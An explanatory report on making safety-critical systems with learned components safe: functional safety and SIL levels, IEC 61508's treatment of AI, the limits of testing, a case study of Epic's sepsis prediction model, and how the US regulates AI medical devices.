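# Safety rules for critical systems that contain machine learning, and why they have come late

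## How critical systems are made safe, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include ventilators, defibrillators and radiation therapy machines in hospitals, and the control systems of power grids, gas pipelines and water treatment works. Most software in these systems follows rules that engineers wrote, but some now contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data (machine learning), so no programmer writes the rules they apply. A hospital may use software trained on thousands of scans that radiologists have labelled to mark suspected tumours on new scans. An energy plant may use a model like the one described in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which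 forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread so that operators can see where danger is building.

Engineers had methods with a good record for making critical systems safe long before those systems contained machine learning. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, cites commercial jets as an example. In 2022 their fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

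Functional safety, the part of the discipline that matters most here, keeps the risk from malfunctioning control systems at a tolerable level. Risk in this sense combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so someone has to decide what level is tolerable. That level depends on context. For example, people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

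### One hazard, followed through the steps

The usual steps are hazard analysis, risk assessment, choice of safeguards, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, monitoring, and (in some industries) certification. A pressure vessel in a gas plant shows how they fit together. The layout follows a diagram from ISA (2024), a professional society for automation, and the numbers are illustrative.

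Engineers begin with hazard analysis, in which they identify what could go wrong. For example, an inlet valve could stick open, raising the pressure until the vessel bursts. They then carry out a risk assessment, estimating how often each hazard could occur and how much harm it could do. Suppose the pressure rises out of control once every ten years despite the plant's ordinary controls, and a burst could kill several workers. If the company and its regulator will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, further safeguards must prevent a burst in all but one of every 2,000 such events.

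The engineers next decide how to reduce the risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the order of preference in European machinery practice, in which engineers design the hazard out if possible, otherwise add a protective device, and warn users about whatever risk remains. A stronger vessel might be best, but here the engineers settle for a protective device made of a pressure sensor, a safety controller and a shutdown valve.

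Engineers then write the safety requirements. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes two kinds. One specifies what the safety function must do, which here is to close the valve within two seconds once the pressure passes 40 bar. The other specifies how reliably it must do so, here with no more than one failure in 2,000 demands. To meet these requirements, a programmer writes the rule into the controller, and the hardware team adds a second sensor in case the first fails.

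Verification checks that a component meets its specification. A reviewer traces the line of code back to the 40-bar requirement, and a tester feeds in readings of 39.9 and then 40.1 bar. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its purpose in real use, which here means whether the limits of 40 bar and two seconds keep the vessel intact with gas flowing at the full rate. A controller can pass verification and fail validation if the requirement was wrong. After start-up, staff test the valve at intervals, log every trip and reassess the system when anything changes. Where the law or the customer requires a certificate, an outside body examines the records of all this work.

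In many industries those records take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has a top claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two, with the assumptions written out. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The claim that it always finds them rests on the assumption that body heat shows through their clothing, so the safety case may have to restrict what workers wear. (A later section describes AMLAS, a method for building such arguments for learned components.)

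### Integrity levels

A rate of one failure in 2,000 demands places the shutdown function at safety integrity level 3, or SIL 3. A safety integrity level sets how reliable a safety function must be, and so how strict its development must be. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), from which railways, machinery makers and process plants have derived their own standards. The hourly bands below, from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, apply to functions in frequent or continuous use. For a function like the vessel's shutdown, which may sit idle for years, the standard uses failures per demand.

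| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1, in the National Academies' illustration, and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft SIL 4.

As Adler and Klaes point out, these numbers apply only to random hardware faults, such as a sensor burning out. Software does not wear out, so its faults are design mistakes present from the first day, and the standard sets no failure rate for them. Instead, it has tables of development measures, such as reviews, coding rules and kinds of test, and requires more or stricter measures at higher SILs. It does not define how to measure the effectiveness of each one. Relying on disciplined development instead of a measured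 failure rate is reasonable as long as a competent reviewer can read the code and trace it back to a requirement.

### Binding rules and voluntary standards

The law determines whether anyone has to follow IEC 61508. Regulations are binding, and a company that breaks one can lose its licence or access to its market. Standards codify practice that a profession already accepts, and they are usually voluntary. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft part of the next edition of IEC 61508, describes IEC publications as "recommendations for international use".

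The EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, requires that a fault in control software not lead to a hazardous situation. It leaves the detail to supporting standards, which manufacturers follow to show that they comply. British authorities also want developers to demonstrate that a system is safe. This normally means showing that it conforms to standards, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a UK engineering institution. Where no standard exists, a developer can argue from first principles that the system is safe.

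A gap in a voluntary standard can therefore keep a product off the market. Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that manufacturers could hardly show compliance with a functional safety standard if a safety-relevant function used AI. As a result, they wrote, some autonomous machines might not be sold in Europe, even where they would make work safer.

### What IEC 61508 contains on AI

The edition in force dates from 2010. Its best-known reference to AI is a row in a table of software techniques that marks "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, there is no recommendation for or against the technique, according to *AI at work* (2021).

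People disagree about what the row means. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advice against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, verify and test. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read it more narrowly. In their view, the row covers AI that corrects or reconfigures a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable, but not AI that performs the control function itself.

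The wording favours Braband and Schäbe. The standard's explanation of the entry describes systems that forecast and correct faults using rules drawn from the specification, which sounds much more like the expert systems of the 1980s than a neural network. But the narrow reading does not help a developer much, because even if the row does not forbid a learned safety function, nothing else in the tables explains how to build one acceptably. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, found "no usable information" on the subject in IEC 61508.

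A third edition is expected in early 2027 (The 61508 Association, *Standards Development*). Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition sorts software into three technology classes. Existing techniques are enough to develop and review class I software, but only partly enough for class II, and they don't work for class III. The draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment covers class I. It covers class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion document that was still in draft in October 2026. It excludes class III, although integrity levels may still apply to the hardware that runs it.

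The companion builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). In addition to the technology classes, the new scheme grades how a system uses AI on six levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where the AI is not part of a safety function and is separated enough that it cannot affect one. Existing methods are enough for level D. The hydrogen model described earlier would be easy to accommodate if it only informed operators and could not affect the safety functions, but not if it closed the valve.

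Carmakers already have some guidance of their own, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the guidance shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and the tools. It also presupposes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the learned component. The paper finds that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time.

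### Where a learned component disturbs the steps

Suppose the owner of the gas plant wants to catch runaways earlier. Engineers train a model on years of readings from dozens of sensors, and it closes the valve when it predicts a dangerous rise in pressure. Hazard analysis and risk assessment stay largely the same, because the vessel would burst just as violently whatever is inside the controller. Braband and Schäbe therefore treat the control system as a black box when they assign its SIL.

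The difficulties start with the requirements, because a reviewer no longer has a sentence with "40 bar" in it to trace. According to Chapter 3 of the National Academies report, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. For some tasks, such as recognizing a car in an image, nobody could write the requirement in terms of pixels anyway. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. The gap widens as the system's surroundings get more complex.

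A specification made of examples is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This is often true, but it is hard to guarantee that some algorithms will respond this way, and a dangerous pressure pattern may closely resemble a harmless one.

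The National Academies' account of machine learning errors concentrates on computer vision, where several causes combine. The image may be ambiguous, as when it shows a distant object in fog or at dusk. The training data may have gaps, and the people who label the images make mistakes. Learning methods favour common cases over rare ones because that lowers the average error, but in safety work the rare cases are often the fatal ones. A model may also rely on a coincidence in the data, as when one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

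Adler and Klaes put the usual misclassification rate for common tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many current safeguards. SIL 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. The comparison is rough, since one wrong classification need not cause a dangerous failure of the whole system; a car's camera, for example, captures the same pedestrian many times. But even the lowest of those misclassification rates is ten times the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows. A machine learning model also doesn't fit the standard's basic distinction between hardware that fails at random and software that contains mistakes. Braband and Schäbe would resolve this by counting the model's errors toward the allowed rate of random failures, as though the model were a part that sometimes breaks, which requires knowing its error rate.

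Machine learning also makes verification harder. Mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour exist, but they cover restricted cases, such as changes to an image below a set size, and they do not scale to large networks. Attackers can fool a vision system by making small alterations to an image or putting stickers on a real object. The National Academies found that accuracy on RobustBench, a benchmark of resistance to such attacks, had not risen much above 70 per cent. Controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) can be highly effective and still become unstable. Since engineers mostly cannot prove how these systems will behave, they rely on testing.

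Validation holds only for the operational domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather, patients or airspace. Even within that domain, the data a model receives in use may differ from its training data. This is called distribution shift, and it has three main causes. First, the training set may have included too few examples from part of the domain. Second, engineers may have trained the model on simulations that differ from reality, because real examples of rare dangers are scarce. Third, the mix of cases may change. For example, when an imaging model trained at a university hospital is used at one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients, cases that were rare can become common and raise the error rate, even though the software is unchanged. At the gas plant, a new pump or a different gas supply could have the same effect.

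Many settings also produce things that no one had seen when the system was trained, such as a new type of vehicle or a new disease. The National Academies call these settings open worlds. A system in an open world has to notice when something is new and respond cautiously, and its makers have to collect examples, retrain the system and verify it again. Monitoring, which for the old pressure switch meant a periodic valve test, becomes a permanent part of development. Each retraining also produces a new component, and the evidence gathered for the old one does not automatically apply to it.

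The obvious safeguard is a detector that recognises unfamiliar conditions and hands over control or shuts the system down. A car designed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, can use satellite positioning to confirm the road, but judging the light and the fog takes a camera and, usually, another learned component, which makes errors of its own. Detecting new kinds of object is harder. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so if a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that didn't matter in training, the network may represent it as a familiar one. Engineers cannot solve this by collecting novel examples to train the detector on, because the examples are no longer novel once collected. They can hold some back for testing, but they have to assume that these resemble the novel cases the system will meet, which nobody can check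 before deployment.

The last difficulty in the catalogue is that safety engineers habitually try to remove uncertainty, whereas a system with imperfect perception has to act sensibly while uncertain. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. To do this well, the component must report its uncertainty accurately. If it gives a 99 per cent chance that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, that should happen 99 times in a hundred. Engineers call such estimates calibrated, but calibration too holds only in conditions like those in which it was measured.

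### How far testing can go

If so much rests on testing, it matters how much testing can prove. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that a component as bad as p would manage it no more than one time in twenty:

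(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the denominator is very nearly −p, so n is about 3/p.

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that means 2,995 trials without a failure. A laboratory can do this in an afternoon if the trials are images on a disk. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in all to make the same claim.

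To show a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the strict end of SIL 4, a tester needs three billion hours of operation without a failure. One unit would take about 342,000 years. Ten thousand units running day and night would take 34 years, and after any change to the software in that time, the hours already logged might no longer count. Even the lenient end of SIL 4 requires 300 million hours, a figure Braband and Schäbe also give, noting that such quantities are hard to accumulate in practice.

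The vessel's target of one failure in 2,000 demands would require 6,000 clean trials, which is modest by comparison. But real runaways happen once in ten years, so the trials would have to be simulated, which introduces a shift between simulated and real conditions. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and a thousand consecutive video frames of the same pedestrian are nowhere near a thousand independent trials. The result also applies only to conditions that occur in the same proportions as in the test, so three thousand clean trials in sunshine show very little about performance in snow.

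The same arithmetic applies to programmed software. Nobody has ever tested a SIL 4 controller for three billion hours. Engineers accepted such controllers because they had other evidence, chiefly a short rule that a reviewer could read and a record of how it was written. With a learned component, much of that evidence is missing, so engineers have to rely more on testing, which could never be sufficient alone.

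One way to reduce the burden is to analyse the model itself. Braband and Schäbe do this for a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number. They can calculate its error rate directly when they know how that number is distributed. They call the example academic, because in practice the true distribution is unknown. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reports significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for something as complicated as a camera that detects obstacles for a car.

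Another way is to back up the learned component with a function that contains no AI. This is easy at the gas plant. The engineers keep the old 40-bar trip and let the model close the valve earlier but never hold it open. The old trip alone then has to meet the one-in-2,000 requirement, and they know how to verify it. If a shutdown is itself harmless, the worst a bad prediction can do is cause a needless one. This works because a simple rule for danger already existed. No such rule exists for spotting a tumour or a pedestrian, which is usually why people use machine learning for those tasks.

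## A sepsis alert used in hospitals without premarket review

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. Hospitals therefore want software that warns them before a doctor would notice. More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without premarket review, a regulator's examination of a product before it may be sold.

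### How a score becomes an alert

The first version was a logistic regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning. It multiplies each item of patient data by a weight learned from past cases, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The data come from the patient's electronic record, and in this version they included orders for antibiotics.

Both the original model and its successor give each patient a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes for everyone in the emergency department or on a ward at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). When a score passes a threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. Lowering the threshold catches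 more cases but also causes more false alarms.

The software can harm patients even though it does not treat them. Staff may come to rely on it and miss a case of sepsis that it fails to flag, or false alarms may take up time that other patients need.

### The 2021 evaluation

Andrew Wong had earlier led a test of the original model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a model on patients whom the developer did not use. The team looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the stays to between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of them.

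The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The model raised an alert on nearly one in five patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, a figure that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Put another way, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) was about 33 per cent. In 1,000 hospital stays with these rates, about 70 patients have sepsis and the model flags about 180. Only 23 of the flagged patients are among the 70:

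180 ÷ 23 ≈ 8 patients checked for each true case

The other 157 alerts are false, and 47 patients with sepsis never trigger one. The Michigan researchers likewise put the chance that a flagged patient had sepsis at 12 per cent. Staff would therefore have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case, assuming they responded only to each patient's first alert. A nurse who picked patients at random would have to check about 14. The alert therefore saved some work, but less than Epic's figures implied.

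The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from how Epic had defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. A warning would be most useful in the cases clinicians miss. This is an example of the semantic gap described in the previous section. Although the model was very simple, reading every weight in its formula would not have closed the gap, because the fault was in the examples that served as the specification.

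Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. That difference matters a great deal to a hospital, which buys the alert to catch sepsis its doctors haven't yet recognized.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study that tested the original model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. On those data the model did no better than chance. A model that takes antibiotic orders as an input can raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspects an infection. This looks like a successful prediction in the records but is of no use on the ward.

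Performance also varied between hospitals. External validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital could not have used a single validation figure from the developer to predict where in that range the model's performance would fall for its own patients.

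### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that replaced the formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

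Wong and colleagues tested the new version on data from 227,091 hospital visits, collected as the model ran in ordinary use. Of these visits, 3.3 per cent involved sepsis. To compare sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
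| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model is a real improvement on the original, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four sites. With the original, staff would have had to check 7 to 14 flagged patients per case instead of 4 to 8. When the researchers count only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), the new model's AUC falls only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it catches, the typical warning comes 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician acts.

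Staff have to check four to eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis, but the software rescores each patient every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts for the same person. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total considerably, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

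The thresholds in the table also show why a hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour of care, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to discard scores from that hour when no blood count was available. These patients were 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42 per cent of the hospital's sepsis patients (0.60 × 0.70).

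Two features of the study could make the model look better than it is. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as cases. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues think the second effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use and the older one had already been raising alerts. They did not test whether the model reduces deaths. Their results also do not apply to a hospital that skips the local adjustment, since all four sites had made it.

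### The exemption for decision support

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets all four criteria below. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a sepsis alert, following the examples in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

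| Criterion | A sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test instrument or sensor | Single lab results are acceptable; frequent repeated readings may count as a pattern |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Met, if the inputs satisfy the first criterion |
| It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional | Not met, because an alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
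| It lets the professional review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Not met, because there is too little time for review |

The FDA counts software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alert. The agency's reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated suggestion too much, which gets worse when they have to act quickly. A nurse who must decide in minutes is unlikely to work out why a score rose from 12 to 40.

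The FDA's reading is more convincing for sepsis than it would be for, say, a list of asthma drugs. An early warning is useful because it gets staff to act before the signs are obvious to them, and the better it does this, the more they have to trust it. A developer could still reply that the score only draws attention to a patient, and that the nurse can read the same record and decide independently. The Act's wording leaves room for that argument, especially if the screen shows which measurements raised the score.

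The model spread without review partly because the FDA did not settle on its strict reading of the Act until 2022. Epic had released the model two years after the Act, and hundreds of hospitals already had the software by 2022. Under the strict reading, software that supports time-critical decisions fails the third criterion and is not exempt. The model could also spread because FDA guidance is not binding. It describes how the agency interprets the law, and a developer that interprets the law differently can keep supplying its product unless the agency takes action.

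The FDA defended its 2022 position in January 2025, when it denied a citizen petition, but relaxed it in January 2026. As the National Law Review explains, the revision dropped time-critical decisions from the third criterion. The agency also said it would not enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Sepsis alerts gain little from this, because urgency still counts against them under the fourth criterion and the FDA kept them on its list of devices. In the FDA's example, a heart-risk calculator can avoid enforcement if it predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

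Regulators can review this kind of product. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis alert from a rival company, Bayesian Health, under a regulation written specifically for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. Many US hospitals still use an alert that came into wide use without such a review.

### A transparency rule and its repeal

For a time, another federal rule partly filled the gap. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and more than 96 per cent of US hospitals use certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Since January 2025, developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how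 the developer validated it and how well it performs. People often call such a summary a model card. Developers also had to carry out risk management.

ONC is now abolishing both duties. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026) sets out. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, but it still removes the model cards. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

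ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor software, which have time to read them.

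The commenters have the stronger argument, although a card alone would not have exposed the original sepsis model, because it would have carried Epic's own performance figures, which had misled hospitals. But an informed committee that read about the billing codes and the antibiotic orders would have had reason to test the model before switching it on. ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak in this case, since the FDA had jurisdiction over sepsis alerts but did not review this one before it spread. After December, a hospital that wants the same facts will have to require them in its contract with the supplier.

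The two agencies' policies also conflict. The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption describe their software's algorithm, data and validation results in plain language, which is much of what the model cards contained. That recommendation remains, but it is voluntary and applies only to developers who want to stay outside device regulation.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

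Some hospitals write their own prediction software. The four criteria in the Cures Act concern what software is for and how it works, regardless of who wrote it. But the transparency rule covered only tools that developers supplied with certified software, so it did not cover a hospital's own model.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. The law would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan in interviews with the professional society RAPS for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

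There is a good case for treating these models differently. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients avoids much of the distribution shift that hurt Epic's original model, and the people who built it are on hand to investigate errors or turn it off. Device review suits a product that a company sells in the same form to many customers, and it could be slow and expensive for a model that one hospital retrains often. Wong and colleagues also note that the reported performance of COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, two sepsis models that came from university hospitals, has generally been better than that of Epic's revised version.

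But a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous when the hospital wrote the software, and a hospital that assesses its own model can repeat Epic's mistake of choosing a convenient definition of success. Academic centres also treat some of the hardest patients to predict. In the 2026 evaluation, the two sites made up only of such specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, had the lowest AUCs. The boundary between commercial and hospital-built software would also be hard to draw. Epic's second version is a commercial product that each hospital adjusts with its own data, and a model built at a university may later go to smaller partner hospitals, where the patients are different and there may be no data scientists to check it.

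The Michigan evaluations suggest that a reasonable minimum for the new framework would be to require hospitals to test the alert on their current patients before it goes live, and again whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. The tests would need to use a definition of sepsis that does not depend on a doctor having already spotted it. Few hospitals outside academic medicine have the staff to run such tests, and a law limited to academic centres would not help them.

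## Medical devices with learned components under the US Food and Drug Administration

Bayesian Health's sepsis alert needed clearance because the FDA counts it as a medical device. The agency also counts most software that reads scans, measures how well a heart pumps or suggests a diagnosis, although the exemption for decision support removes some of it from the agency's oversight. How much a company must prove before selling such a product depends on which of three routes it takes, and nearly all companies take the least demanding one.

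### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (bandages, for example), class II (most software that reads scans) and class III (implanted defibrillators). A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The evidence must be about that device and usually includes clinical trials.

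Most class II devices instead go through clearance, also called 510(k) after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

De Novo classification is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but poses only low or moderate risk. If the FDA accepts the evidence, it writes a regulation for that type of device, often with tests that every later product must pass, and the first product can then serve as a predicate. The FDA created the regulation for sepsis software this way in 2024, when it granted the company Prenosis a De Novo classification for its sepsis tool, and this made the clearance route available to Bayesian Health.

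Equivalent devices can use different algorithms. The reviewer first checks that the new device has the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the reviewer considers whether the difference raises new kinds of safety questions, and whether the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Suppose a neural network that finds lung nodules replaces an older program with hand-written rules. Both have the same purpose, and a company can test both on the same scans, so the reviewer can usually assess the technical difference from test results. Nobody has to trace the network's behaviour back to a written requirement, which is why machine learning has fitted into this route more easily than into functional safety standards.

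The weakness of this process is that each device is compared with an earlier one, its predicate, and the first in the line may have had little evidence behind it. Small losses can also add up. As an illustration, if a device could be cleared with a sensitivity up to two percentage points below its predicate's, then after five such steps the newest device could be ten points less sensitive than the original, even though it and every device in between had passed their comparisons. Reviewers also look at absolute performance, and the tests written into De Novo regulations set some minimum standards, so a decline that large is unlikely to go unnoticed.

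By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association says more than 96 per cent went through clearance, 24x7 reported. That leaves roughly 60 for the other two routes, most of them De Novo.

### The evidence behind the clearances

Windecker, Baj and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 903 AI-enabled devices for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). According to the summaries, 505 of the devices, or 56 per cent, had a clinical performance study, and the makers of another 218 had done no such study. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning the maker ran the software on stored data. Only 41 followed patients forward in time, and 12 assigned patients at random to care with or without the device. Fewer than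 a third gave separate results for men and women.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. More than half of the summaries left out the size of the training set, and 95.5 per cent left out the demographic make-up of the patients. A hospital therefore usually cannot tell from the public record whether its patients resemble those in the training data.

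These figures probably understate the evidence somewhat. Reviewers see confidential files that the summaries leave out, and some devices need no clinical study. Software that removes noise from an MRI image, for example, can be tested well on a bench. Retrospective tests also help show what a program can find by itself, but they cannot show what happens when a tired radiologist works with it, or whether patients end up better off. When the FDA asked for comments on monitoring in 2025, it similarly noted that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions, according to Medical Device Network.

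Recalls give a rough idea of what goes wrong after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, or about 6 per cent. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial.

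The study cannot show that the missing trials caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls, perhaps because they sell to more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, or because they rush products to market. In the US, a recall can also be just a software patch.

The opposite problem worries me less than it should worry a regulator: errors that nobody reports.

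If software misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may not learn of the tumour for a year or more, and may never connect the error with the software. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for the 691 devices they studied. Of those reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death. One would expect those proportions if staff report a frozen screen much more reliably than a wrong answer.

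### A trial of 106,000 women

The best evidence for any device of this kind comes from Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

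Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. An earlier report from the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

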